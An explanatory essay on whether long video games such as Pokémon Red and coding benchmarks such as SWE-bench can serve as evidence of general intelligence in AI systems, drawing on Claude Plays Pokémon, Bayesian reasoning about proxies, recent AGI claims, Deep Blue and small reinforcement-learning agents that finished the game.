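# Pokémon, coding tasks and the question of what would show general intelligence in an AI system

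## What it means for a task to stand for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth and competence of a capable human across cognitive tasks, rather than skill at one kind of work. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers, companies and onlookers rely on measurable proxies. Since 2025, long video games (above all the early Pokémon titles) and programming tasks have been among the most discussed, but people disagree about what success at either shows.

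Claude Opus 4.5 illustrates the difficulty of letting one task stand for general intelligence. Anthropic released the model on 24 November 2025 and called it the best in the world for coding, as Willison (2025) noted the same day in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model outscored every human candidate who had ever taken the company's two-hour exam for performance engineers. Within weeks, the same model was playing Pokémon Red, a children's game from the 1990s, on a public livestream. It spent about four days walking in circles around a gym, the building where its next opponent waited, and trying to get through the walls, when it could have reached the entrance by cutting down a small tree.

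### What AGI means

The term AGI came into use around 2007 as a contrast to narrow AI, such as a chess program. Benjamin Todd's 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* compares four prominent definitions. Researchers at Google DeepMind ask whether a system matches the median skilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and more than twenty co-authors list ten cognitive capabilities and compare AI with human performance on each. Geoffrey Hinton, also a Turing Award winner, requires an AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks that humans do. OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system might do most office jobs and still fall short on one of Bengio's ten capabilities, and under OpenAI's definition, skill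 at a video game matters only to the extent that it predicts performance at paid work. All four definitions require breadth, so under any of them a single skill, however excellent, is at most evidence that a system has the other abilities AGI requires.

### What the two tasks consist of

In Pokémon Red, the player explores a two-dimensional map of towns, caves and mazes, catches creatures and trains them to fight, and wins eight badges from gym leaders. The game ends with battles against four expert trainers and a champion. A person plays by looking at the screen and pressing buttons. A language model takes in text and images but produces only text, so it needs a harness, which is software that feeds it observations, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its actions.

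Claude Plays Pokémon, the livestream on which Opus 4.5 got lost, has a fairly simple harness. Its developer, David Hershey of Anthropic, described it in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. An overlay on the screen helps the model interpret the game world, and because the model often misreads pixel art, the harness also supplies facts directly from the game's memory. The model then writes a paragraph about its situation and chooses a button. In one such paragraph, it notes that a wild Zubat has appeared on its way to a map coordinate and decides to flee to save resources. The harness presses the button, the model gets a new view of the game, and the cycle repeats. The model receives nothing between views, so it does not see its character walk or hear it bump into a tree. Hershey also built a memory system in which the model keeps notes, because it cannot hold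 the whole game in view at once.

A run can take hundreds of thousands of these steps. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* recorded that Opus 4.5 had all eight badges by early 2026, but at 230,000 steps it was stuck on the boulder puzzles of Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles. A later model, Opus 4.7, finished the game in May 2026.

Fixing a software issue is a more contained job. An issue is a user's report of a fault or missing feature in a program. The model receives the report and the program's code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. One real issue, from the web framework Django, was that a login routine queried the database even when the username was missing. The human programmer fixed it by adding two lines that end the routine early in that case. The model gets credit only if its change passes every test in a set it cannot see.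 Some of these tests fail on the old code and check that the issue is resolved, while others already pass and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. Here too, the model works through a harness, which opens files and runs commands.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The best-known example in programming is *SWE-bench* (2023), which has 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects. Claude 2, the strongest model of the time, resolved 1.96% of them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a smaller version with 500 tasks, checked by human engineers. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on this version at release, a record according to Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5*. Pokémon Red is a benchmark only in a loose sense, because it is one long task and the models playing it have had different harnesses and no common limit on steps. However,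 Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University points out in Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence* that a game lets observers follow a model's decisions towards one goal over a long period, whereas most benchmarks consist of separate questions whose answers are marked separately.

Scores on public tasks are also harder to interpret because of contamination, which occurs when the text a language model learns from includes a test's tasks, its answers or a walkthrough. Much of that text comes from the internet, where such material may appear. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports tests of whether several models remembered the benchmark. When asked about one issue in the astronomy library Astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the function that the human fix had changed and quoted a programmer's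 comment word for word, all without access to the code. A model that remembers this much may well be able to fix the fault unaided, but passing the test is no longer good evidence that it can.

### Three readings of "proxy"

Calling Pokémon or coding a proxy for general intelligence can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between these meanings without noticing.

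On one reading, passing a task is sufficient to show general intelligence, because a system without it would be very unlikely to pass. Anyone who infers AGI from coding skill alone relies on this reading. Todd wrote his essay in reply to a growing number of people on social media who said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 were already AGI. But Anthropic says that its own coding exam does not test collaboration, communication or the instincts that engineers develop over years. An employer can accept those gaps when testing people, because people who write excellent code under time pressure nearly always have many other abilities, such as finding their way into a building, but a model that codes equally well may not have them.

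On another reading, passing the task is necessary for general intelligence, so failure is strong evidence against generality, while success only removes one objection. Todd reasons this way when he cites Pokémon among his grounds for denying that current systems are AGI. He argues that the game takes days but is far easier and more neatly defined than most white-collar jobs, and that frontier models still could not match children at it. GPT and Gemini models had finished the original game by January 2026, but Mint adds that their harnesses may account for much of their success, so Todd's point holds best against models with little help. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* similarly argues that an AI unable to handle an unfamiliar game, which is a controlled and simplified environment, is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world.

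The necessary reading also has a weakness, because a task can demand abilities that have little to do with intelligence. A blind person could not play Pokémon Red from its screen, but nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a 2026 post by Julian Bradshaw and a friend who had followed the stream closely, attributes part of Opus 4.5's trouble in Victory Road to poor vision, since the model could not make out the floor switches onto which it had to push the boulders. The post treats vision for pixelated graphics as arguably separate from general reasoning. Commenters who had also watched the stream disputed part of this, at least for the next model, Opus 4.6, which they thought could see the switches but often dismissed them as decoration. If they are right, that failure was one of reasoning and is stronger evidence against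 general intelligence.

The most modest reading is that scores tend to rise as general ability rises. *SWE-bench* makes a claim of this sort in its abstract, which calls advances on the benchmark "steps towards" models that are more practical, intelligent and autonomous. Hershey's use of Pokémon to see how each new Claude model is doing requires nothing stronger. But a tendency across many cases can be very weak evidence about one case. In a primary school, shoe size rises with reading ability because both rise with age, yet some children with large feet cannot read. A benchmark might likewise track general ability across several years of models, then stop doing so once developers begin to train for it, because that training can raise scores without raising general ability.

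### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the difference between these readings exact. Write G for "the system is generally intelligent". Then the belief in G after a pass is

P(G | pass) = P(pass | G) × P(G) ÷ [P(pass | G) × P(G) + P(pass | not G) × P(not G)]

where P(pass | G) is the probability that a general system passes and P(pass | not G) the probability that a non-general one does.

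Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being general before the test, and that general systems pass 95% of the time and non-general systems 50% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 would be general, of which 95 would pass, and 900 would not be general, of which 450 would pass. General systems would therefore make up about 17% of those that pass (95 of 545) and about 1% of those that fail (5 of 455). Passing this test works tolerably well as a necessary condition for generality but badly as a sufficient indicator, because a failure cuts the probability that a system is general to roughly a tenth of what it was, while a pass less than doubles it.

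If non-general systems pass only 1% of the time and everything else stays the same, 9 of the 900 pass, along with the same 95 general systems. A pass then raises the probability that a system is general to 95 in 104, or about 91%.

| Non-general systems that pass | Belief in generality after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 51% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 91% | 0.6% |

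Raising the rate at which general systems pass hardly helps. If they passed every time while non-general systems still passed half the time, a pass would raise the belief to 18% instead of 17%. How well a test works as a sufficient indicator depends on how rarely non-general systems pass it, and the task's difficulty matters only through its effect on that rate. The starting belief also matters, since someone who began at 1% would reach only about 49% after a pass on the strictest test in the table.

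Failing a task is only weak evidence against general intelligence if general systems often fail it too. Suppose that, because of awkward graphics, a general system passed only 60% of the time and other systems passed 50% of the time. A failure would then lower the estimated probability that a system is general from 10% to about 8%. It therefore matters whether Opus 4.5 failed to see the switches or failed to think about them.

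It is hard to say how often non-general systems finish Pokémon Red, but at least one has. Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, finished the game on 23 September 2026, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*. Jev receives a list of options with some facts attached and picks one. It is not a language model, and it does not read the screen or write text. TypeSafe says that open-ended tasks suit a language model better. Jev also had a great deal of help. Claude Opus 5 watched the game log and rewrote the options when Jev got stuck, viewers sent in tips, and the harness's list of changes ran to 474 entries. Credit for the finish seems to belong to this whole arrangement, including Opus 5 and the humans, and the arrangement seems hardly narrow. The finish alone is therefore poor evidence about whichever model was making the choices. In another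 developer's project, a first version in which Jev chose the buttons directly never left the starting town.

How often non-general systems pass a test depends on how the test is run, including the harness. Hershey told Engadget that he could easily have programmed a route through the game for Claude to follow, but that he would then have learned only how well it follows instructions. With such a route, almost any competent program would pass. Contamination also raises the pass rate, because a system can use remembered answers in place of skill. Unlimited time raises it too, because a system that tries things more or less randomly gets more chances to find the answer.

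Estimating how often non-general systems pass is also somewhat circular, because it requires knowing which systems are not general, and for the strongest language models that is in dispute. If a clearly narrow system, such as Jev or a scripted route, passes a version of the test, that version is too easy. If all the clearly narrow systems fail, the version may still be too easy, because a narrow system that nobody has built yet could pass it.

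## The case for one demanding task: long games and coding

Some people believe that a single task can be good evidence of general intelligence if it draws on so many abilities that a narrow system is bound to fail somewhere. Long games and programming are the usual candidates because of the abilities they demand. Programming is also proposed because of what a system that can program could go on to do, which might include building a better AI.

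### Why a long game

In June 2024, David Hershey was helping Anthropic's customers build agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. He explains in MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025) that he wanted a project of his own to learn on, and picked the one that sounded the most fun. A colleague had already tried connecting Claude to Pokémon. Hershey did not set out to test for general intelligence, but he tried the game again with each new model. The Information reports that Claude 3 Sonnet could not get the game going. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left the player's house and wandered around, and in October an updated version obtained its first Pokémon. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was beating gym leaders.

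By then the game had become useful as a test. Hershey contrasts it with question-and-answer tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Very few tests show whether a model can take in new information, try something else and make progress, because it is hard to judge the quality of ten hours of work. Progress in Pokémon is easy to judge, because after ten hours the player either has or hasn't beaten a gym leader. Within Anthropic, the game became something of a yardstick for how well a model stays coherent over many hours.

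Staying coherent is hard because the model cannot keep the whole game in its context. In about three days on the stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 16,884 actions and received roughly as many screenshots. After every 30 actions it wrote a summary and could no longer see the original actions and screenshots. Its only other record was its notes, which the harness included in every prompt. If it didn't note that a ladder led to a dead end, it might soon have no record of having climbed it.

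A long game combines abilities that most tests measure separately. The player has to recognise what is on the screen, remember where it has been, plan a route, explore when it has no route, and notice when a plan has failed. Skill at one of these does not make up for lacking another, since a player that wins every battle still has to find its way out of a cave.

Mistakes are also inevitable over such a long run. Suppose a model chooses sensibly 99.9% of the time. On an exam with 1,000 independent questions, it would score about 99.9%. Over 16,884 actions, it would make about 17 mistakes, and its chance of making none would be less than one in 20 million. The outcome of the run therefore depends largely on whether the model recovers from its mistakes. The exam does not measure recovery, because a wrong answer to one question has no effect on the next.

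Several writers on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI, came to trust Pokémon more than exams. One was Dean Valentine, a founder of ZeroPath, a security company that used language models to search large programs for security flaws. In March 2025 he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had greatly improved the company's results in 2024, but that the models released since then had made little difference, even though their published benchmark scores kept rising. Founders of other AI start-ups had told him much the same.

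Valentine thought part of the explanation might be that benchmarks resemble standardised tests. An IQ score is informative about a person's other abilities partly because people do not usually train for IQ tests and human brains did not evolve to do well on them. Neither condition holds for a language model whose developers are competing for high scores. Benchmark questions are also short and self-contained, so they do not test for what Valentine saw as a major weakness of language models, their inability to remember new things without writing them down. He said that in future he would look almost exclusively at his own experience of using the models at work and at tests like Claude Plays Pokémon, where a player sometimes has to recall what it learned half an hour earlier.

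His evidence was anecdotal and came largely from one kind of work. An OpenAI employee who worked on evaluations replied that the gains in mathematics and tightly defined coding were real but narrow, and that it was an open question how far they would generalise. Another commenter raised the problems of the harness and memorised walkthroughs. Performance at the game was also a poor measure of ability in Valentine's own field. In about March 2026, when Claude had still not finished Pokémon Red, a commenter reported that several security auditors agreed that AI had recently become much better at finding faults in code.

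Another advantage of the game is that almost anyone can judge how a model is doing. You have to understand a large program to assess a change to it, but many people played Pokémon as children and know roughly how hard each part is. One commenter on Valentine's post recommended watching the stream for five minutes. The commenter thought Claude was far behind their seven-year-old, and said that even after models could finish Pokémon Red, they would want to see models finish other games too.

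However, people who know the game disagree about how to interpret the model's play. While stuck in Mt. Moon, an early cave, Claude 3.7 Sonnet deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, because the game then returns the player to the last Pokémon Center, which is outside the cave. Engadget described this as one of the model's more novel solutions. An essay on the forum The Motte, in the thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 3, 2025* (2025), treated it as a kind of insanity because the model did it repeatedly in the same place. Both descriptions are probably right. The model needed some understanding of the rules to find the trick, but it kept using it to return to a place it had already left, which showed that it had lost track of why it was in the cave. A viewer would have had to watch more than one attempt to notice the repetition.

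### What failing at a children's game shows

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a LessWrong post from March 2025, argues in detail that failure at the game counts against AGI. Its author, quoting a friend who had watched much of the stream, thought that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned well over short stretches, such as a battle, but lacked executive function, the ability to set goals, decide which matters most and keep attending to them. Anthropic had published a run in which the model won three badges in 35,000 actions. The author estimated that this took about 140 hours, whereas an average person finishes the whole game in 26.

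The argument depends on showing that the problem was more than a bad memory. After the model's second attempt, Hershey gave it a better note-taking system, and its navigation improved. In its third attempt, it lost a battle in Mt. Moon, and the game put it back outside the cave. The model mistook this for having got through the cave and deleted its notes on the route. Better storage could not have prevented this, because the model had misjudged whether it had reached its goal. The friend also noticed that the model could train its Pokémon or move on through the game, but could not do both at once as a person would.

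Since most jobs require people to manage goals over days or weeks, the author saw this as a large gap between current models and AGI. The friend pointed out that even squirrels are reasonably good at pursuing goals, so the ability is not limited to the cleverest humans. But the friend also guessed that the model would have got about ten times further if a person had given it some guidance once an hour. If so, one employee might supervise ten such systems, which would have large economic effects even if none of them were generally intelligent.

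The essay on The Motte reached a similar conclusion from how easy the test was. The game was made for children and does not penalise slow players, and the streamed version had added colour to make the picture clearer. The essay asked how a model that failed under these conditions could be expected to do office work. It put the chance below 50% that an AI would play Pokémon and similar games as well as a child by the end of 2025.

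Some replies to these posts disputed the comparison with children. One commenter on the LessWrong post had got stuck in the first room of Pokémon Red at eight or nine, as Claude 3 Sonnet had. To leave the room, the player must stand on a carpet and press down. This confused enough children that the makers changed how the carpet looked in a later version. Another commenter noted that games seem intuitive to people because their makers test them on people and remove whatever confuses them. The post's author replied that people do get stuck, but they try new things and learn from what went wrong, so even a six-year-old who persisted as long as Claude had would do much better.

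This answers the point about single mistakes but doesn't show which ability Claude lacked. The commenter who had got stuck in the first room suggested separating memory, vision and executive function, and guessed that Claude's executive function might be no worse than a person's, allowing for its poor visual memory. As with the floor switches in Victory Road, watching the stream can't show whether this is right.

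Other replies, on The Motte, objected that nobody had trained Claude to play games. One compared it to a dog that has learned perfect English and picked up some French along the way, and whose mediocre French nobody would hold against it. This is a good reason to be impressed by the model, but the failure is no less relevant to AGI. People learn most games without special preparation, so a test of generality ought to include tasks the system has not been specially prepared for.

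Claude finished the game in 2026. According to *on getting unstuck*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it had steadily improved at several things at once, including memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, until it was just good enough to pass the last obstacles. It had not suddenly gained one missing ability. Added tools also helped. This fits the view that the game tests a combination of abilities, although nobody has tested each one separately across the same models. The follow-up discussion of *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* concedes that Pokémon is not a rigorous benchmark, because a run is too long and expensive to repeat.

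### Why programming

One argument for programming is that it is "AI-complete", a term modelled on "NP-complete" in computer science. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and if a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. By analogy, a task is AI-complete if doing it properly would require solving the general problem of AI.

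Programming might qualify as a test of general intelligence because software nearly always deals with a subject other than programming. Someone writing a payroll program has to know what happens when an employee leaves mid-month, and someone writing a hospital rota program has to know which shifts a tired doctor should not work. Customers often leave out such details, so the programmer must work out what they need and how they will use the software. People want software for almost every purpose, so a system that could do all software work would have to understand almost everything.

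Valentine's company ran into this problem. Its customers had far more security warnings than they could handle, and wanted to hear only about faults in live services, preferably ones that attackers could reach from the internet. Even when Valentine described these circumstances in full, the models kept reporting harmless code as dangerous. They could read the code but did not act on what the customers needed. He suspected that training had taught them to sound clever in conversation. If so, the fault may have been more a matter of habit than of understanding.

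The analogy with NP-completeness is loose, however. Computer scientists have proved that NP-complete problems can be translated into one another, but nobody has shown that every cognitive task can be turned into a programming task. The argument also concerns software work as a whole, and a particular coding task may leave out the part that requires wide understanding. In the Django issue described earlier, someone had already noticed the needless database query, and the tests defined what counted as a solution. A model could add the two missing lines without knowing what anyone used the website for. AI-completeness is therefore a better argument for using a software engineer's whole job as a proxy for general intelligence than for using a set of well-specified issues.

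A second argument is that code is a universal tool. A general-purpose programming language can express any procedure a computer can carry out, so a system that writes and runs programs can in principle search the web, send messages, analyse data or operate other software. If it lacks a tool it needs, it can write one. On this view, coding differs from a skill such as chess because it lets a system act in every digital field.

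*2026*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes an agent that works in roughly this way, although the firm does not say that the agent writes code. A company founder asks the agent to find someone who can promote a product to software engineers. It starts with job titles on LinkedIn, finds them uninformative, and turns to recordings of conference talks. It then checks the Twitter accounts of more than 50 speakers, looks for people who may be ready to leave their jobs, and drafts an email to the most promising one. The whole task takes 31 minutes. A program could carry out each of these steps, but the difficult part is deciding what to look for after the job titles prove useless, and an agent that can write programs may not be able to do that.

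Claude Plays Pokémon shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Hershey had Anthropic's coding agent write much of the project's software, including the screen overlay, so Claude's coding skill made up for some of its trouble with seeing. But the overlay could not show whether Claude had already left Mt. Moon, and a tool is little help if the model does not notice that it needs one.

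### Coding as a cause of AGI

The instrumental route treats coding as a possible cause of AGI. AI systems are software, and researchers improve them by writing code and running experiments. A system that automated this research could build the abilities it lacks, or build a successor that has them. Coding ability would then be a reason to expect AGI later, even if it were poor evidence that the system already has general intelligence.

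Someone who accepts this argument can agree with nearly everything the Pokémon camp says about current models, because a model that cannot find the door of a gym might still write the code for one that can. But the argument depends on three conditions. Skill at coding must extend to the rest of AI research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Automated research must speed up progress even if computing power remains scarce. And the missing abilities must be ones that more research would find reasonably soon. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all three holding would be about 34%.

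The first step may depend on abilities that AI systems lack. In February 2026, a commenter on the LessWrong post *AGI is Here* listed an AI that could replace a junior researcher at a leading laboratory as one of several important thresholds that no system had reached. The commenter thought systems fell short because they lacked long-range planning and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. Viewers of the Pokémon stream had complained about similar gaps. The commenter expected continual learning to require a change in how models are built, and thought a much better solution might take six months or six years to find. If AI systems need these abilities before they can do the research, humans will have to supply them first, and coding skill alone will not start the process.

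Another commenter thought that agents might already have a weak form of continual learning, because they can update their notes and work in groups that check each other. Such an agent may be able to do some research, even if it learns less well than a person. The disagreement is partly about how much of a researcher's work a system with a poor memory could do. A Pokémon run cannot show this, because a laboratory can give its agents written records, automatic tests and human supervisors.

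### Where the two camps disagree

A short exchange on LessWrong shows how the two camps differ. zchuang found the excitement about Claude Plays Pokémon hard to understand and thought that people were confusing benchmarks with trailheads, the places where a path begins. On this view, mathematics benchmarks matter because progress on them could speed up AI research and because they track useful intelligence. zchuang thought that progress on Pokémon led to nothing in particular, and wrote that "it's not a map on intelligence nor of generalisation". The same reasoning about mathematics applies at least as well to code.

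One reply called the game a "good unhobbling eval". Unhobbling a model means removing a limitation that keeps it from using the intelligence it already has, for example by improving its memory. The reply argued that Pokémon should be easy for the leading models, and that they fail only because they lack basic faculties of memory and adaptation that humans have. Success would show that these faculties were no longer obviously missing, provided the improvement was general and not specific to the game. Another reply said that the game tracks agency and the ability to stay coherent over a long time.

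These positions are more compatible than they sound, because zchuang was mainly asking which abilities are worth improving, while the replies were about which abilities models lack. A game can be a useful test for a missing ability even if it does nothing to improve that ability. The sharper disagreement is over zchuang's claim that the game does not track generalisation. The reply's proviso gives this claim considerable support, since finishing a single game cannot show whether the model has improved in general or only at Pokémon.

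zchuang also asked why people had not drawn the same lessons from language models playing chess, and thought that online guides made contamination worse for Pokémon. One of the replies suspected the opposite, because the internet contains so many records of chess positions and moves. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* avoids this problem by using a computer to generate 100 new positions, each with a single best move. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the result as a "lite" version of video game benchmarks that plausibly measures spatial reasoning and planning. But a puzzle with one move gives the player nothing to remember and no mistake to recover from, so it omits what the Pokémon camp values most.

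Some people in the Pokémon camp made a stronger claim that linked the two tasks. The commenter who recommended watching the stream for five minutes wrote that an AI unable to beat Pokémon could not replace a programmer. If that were true, a system good enough to replace a programmer could also beat the game, and people could use either task as a proxy. In late 2025, however, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record on a leading coding benchmark but still spent days walking around a gym in the game.

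This does not quite refute the claim, because fixing issues is only part of a programmer's job. A programmer who compared the model's performance at the two tasks reported that it could write a thousand lines of good code in a day, with some human feedback and review and many written notes. The coding was almost entirely in text, whereas the game required the model to see. Coding may also require less executive function than the commenter assumed, or the programmer may have been supplying it. Whether coding is a good proxy depends heavily on which explanation is right, and a benchmark score does not distinguish between them.

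### The claim that coding agents are already AGI

Around the start of 2026, several people began saying that AGI had arrived, often because of what coding agents could do. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reported in January that Dean Ball had called Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI, or at least said it met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed and thought people should describe clearer milestones instead.

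Sequoia's essay *2026: This is AGI* makes the claim most directly. It defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", a definition it calls functional rather than technical. According to the firm, a person or an AI needs three things to figure something out: knowledge, the ability to reason, and the ability to keep trying different approaches until something works. Language models get knowledge from their initial training, and their reasoning improved with OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024. Sequoia believes that Claude Code and other coding agents gained the third ability in the weeks before the essay, and therefore presents coding agents as the first example of AGI.

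Sequoia acknowledges that its authors are investors with no authority to propose a technical definition. As a venture capital firm, it also has an interest in the answer, because it profits when the companies it backs become more valuable, and the essay urges founders to build products on these agents. The essay's evidence is thin. The recruiting example ends with a draft email, so it does not show whether the candidate was suitable or even replied. The essay also says that agents can now work alone for hours, as generally intelligent people can, but later estimates that they work reliably for only about 30 minutes.

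Whether a system meets Sequoia's definition depends largely on which things it has to figure out. Opus 4.5 could navigate a large program but not a Pokémon gym, and the definition does not specify how many such failures AGI allows. Todd applies a stricter test to OpenAI's definition, under which an employer should prefer an AI to a human for almost any job. He thinks current systems clearly fail it.

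*AGI is Here*, by a writer who goes by Gordon, gives more specific criteria. An AGI should be able to think, plan, achieve goals and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. Gordon thinks it is hard to deny that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 meet the first three. He calls them "minimum viable AGI", meaning they are only just general enough to count as AGI. His main evidence is that he writes code with these models every day and can delegate more to them than he would to a junior engineer.

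The fourth criterion is the difficult one. Gordon admits that the models cannot make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blames the harness and expects that advances in robotics would soon fix this. Todd rejects this kind of reasoning. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills. Where better software would close a gap, he considers building that software a large part of the challenge, so AGI has not arrived until somebody has built it. Commenters on Gordon's post also questioned his evidence. One said that he was using the models mostly in the area they were designed for, and that their competence fell steeply elsewhere. Gordon later said that he had not been trying to make a rigorous argument and had written the post mainly because the state of AI alarmed him.

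Others who made similar claims relied less on coding. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss AGI as a distraction, although he had found most agents in 2025 unimpressive. He expected the improvement in 2026 to come from large groups of models working together. After the release of GPT-6 Astra that September, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accused independent critics of moving the threshold for AGI towards superintelligence. Forrester has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises businesses on technology, but it says it wrote down its criteria in August 2025, before the model existed.

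The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) argues in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* that the important word is "general", and his case does not rely on coding. Earlier systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, did only what their developers had trained them to do, whereas language models turned out to do many things. He dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI's researchers showed that GPT-3 could handle a wide range of language tasks. Sloan accepts that the models still fail at many tasks, and he distinguishes their immediate generality from the eventual generality of a diligent human, who can work out an unfamiliar problem given time. A model can have much of the first and little of the second, so people may agree about everything it can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

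## The case that no single task is enough

The opposing view is that no single task can show general intelligence in a machine, however many abilities the task requires of a person. A machine may get the same result in a different way, and its builders may do much of the thinking in advance. Chess is the main precedent, because researchers treated it for decades as a test of general intelligence, the way coding and Pokémon are treated now.

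### What chess turned out to require

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, argued in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Nobody can calculate every continuation of a chess game, so people choose which moves to consider, form plans and draw on experience, and it seemed that a machine would have to do much the same. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, and that a program able to do so would be generally intelligent. Such a program might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

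In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games, but it could not talk about poetry. It relied mainly on search, which means trying possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking 12 moves ahead (six by each side) produces 35¹² lines of play, or more than three billion billion. Deep Blue examined about 126 million positions per second, so this would have taken it roughly 850 years. But a program can skip most of these lines. If one reply shows that a move loses the queen, the program doesn't need to examine the other replies. When it considers moves in the best possible order, this shortcut leaves about 2 × 35⁶ positions, or 3.7 billion, which Deep Blue could have examined in half a minute.

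Deep Blue scored the position at the end of each line of moves. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook with a clear path up the board, and added up their values. Deep Blue then picked the move that led to the best score, assuming its opponent also played well. The builders set most of the pattern values by hand, and grandmasters helped prepare the opening moves.

Deep Blue refuted the inference that a machine that can do a task must have the faculty people use for it. People need judgement to play chess well because they cannot examine 126 million positions a second. A machine that can do so needs much less judgement, and its builders can supply some of that judgement as a table of values. The table would not help the machine do anything else. Hofstadter had conceded the point in February 1996, after an earlier version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov. He told the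 *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as people can fly without flapping wings.

The early researchers assumed that a system without general intelligence would almost never play chess at the highest level. Their only evidence was that every strong player they knew of was human.

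### A small network finishes Pokémon Red

Something similar happened with Pokémon in March 2025, while viewers were watching Claude 3.7 Sonnet struggle to leave Mt. Moon. In *Show HN* (2025), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a group of developers announced that they had finished Pokémon Red with a small neural network. *RL Algorithm and Policy*, part of the project's write-up, describes the network, which could not understand the text in the game. It had about 5 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, and took up 20 megabytes. It was about 100,000 times smaller than the large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that the developers compared it with.

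The developers trained the network with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to a numerical reward. At each step, the network received a grey picture of the screen, 72 by 80 pixels, and some facts from the game's memory, then chose a button. According to *Observations*, those facts included a list of the events the player had completed and a mask showing which parts of the screen the network had not yet visited. Without the mask, the network was more likely to keep covering the same ground and never progress. The developers withheld anything a human player could not know, such as an opponent's moves. The network's memory went back about 1,000 steps at most.

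Training took between seven hours and a week, and *Actually Coding the RL System* lists four donated computers, each with one consumer graphics card. Although the hardware was modest, the developers supplied a lot of knowledge about the game. Players have to visit a criminal gang's hideout to advance the story, which a person learns by reading the dialogue. The network could not read it, so the developers gave it extra rewards for reaching key places. According to a reply in the Hacker News thread, without these rewards the network spent too little time in the hideout and wandered the world collecting rewards for exploration. Another participant objected that such rewards add outside intelligence about the game.

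The developers also wrote scripts that handled some tasks automatically. *The Environment* lists those that remained. These scripts gave the player unlimited money, threw away surplus items, took over a number of special moves, and solved the boulder puzzles, the kind of puzzle on which Opus 4.5 was stuck in Victory Road. The developers started each game after the first errand and chose a route that guaranteed the player a Pokémon able to cross water. In *Results*, they say that the network beats the game "with a few caveats". They had seen it win with each script removed one at a time, but did not yet have a stable run with all of them removed.

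The parallel with Deep Blue is imperfect, because Deep Blue played the whole game of chess by the ordinary rules. But the scripts and rewards don't make the Pokémon result trivial. According to the thread, random button presses did not get the player out of the starting town even after billions of steps. The network had learned something, though it is unclear how much of it resembled the planning and memory that supporters of the Pokémon test hope to measure.

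In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained a network on roughly the first 20% of the game. The network had 2 million parameters, or 4 million in a version with memory. It received 2 points for completing an event, 0.005 for each new location, and further points for raising its Pokémon's levels and healing them. A full recovery by one Pokémon was worth 2.5 points. The researchers then varied the rewards and the starting Pokémon to test the effects.

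| Version of the network | Beat the first gym leader | Reached Cerulean City |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rewards, starting with Squirtle | 99% | 85% |
| No reward for new locations | 0% | 0% |
| Ten times the reward for new locations | 4% | 0% |
| Standard rewards, starting with Bulbasaur | 95% | 0% |
| Starting with Bulbasaur, no reward for healing | 97% | 26% |

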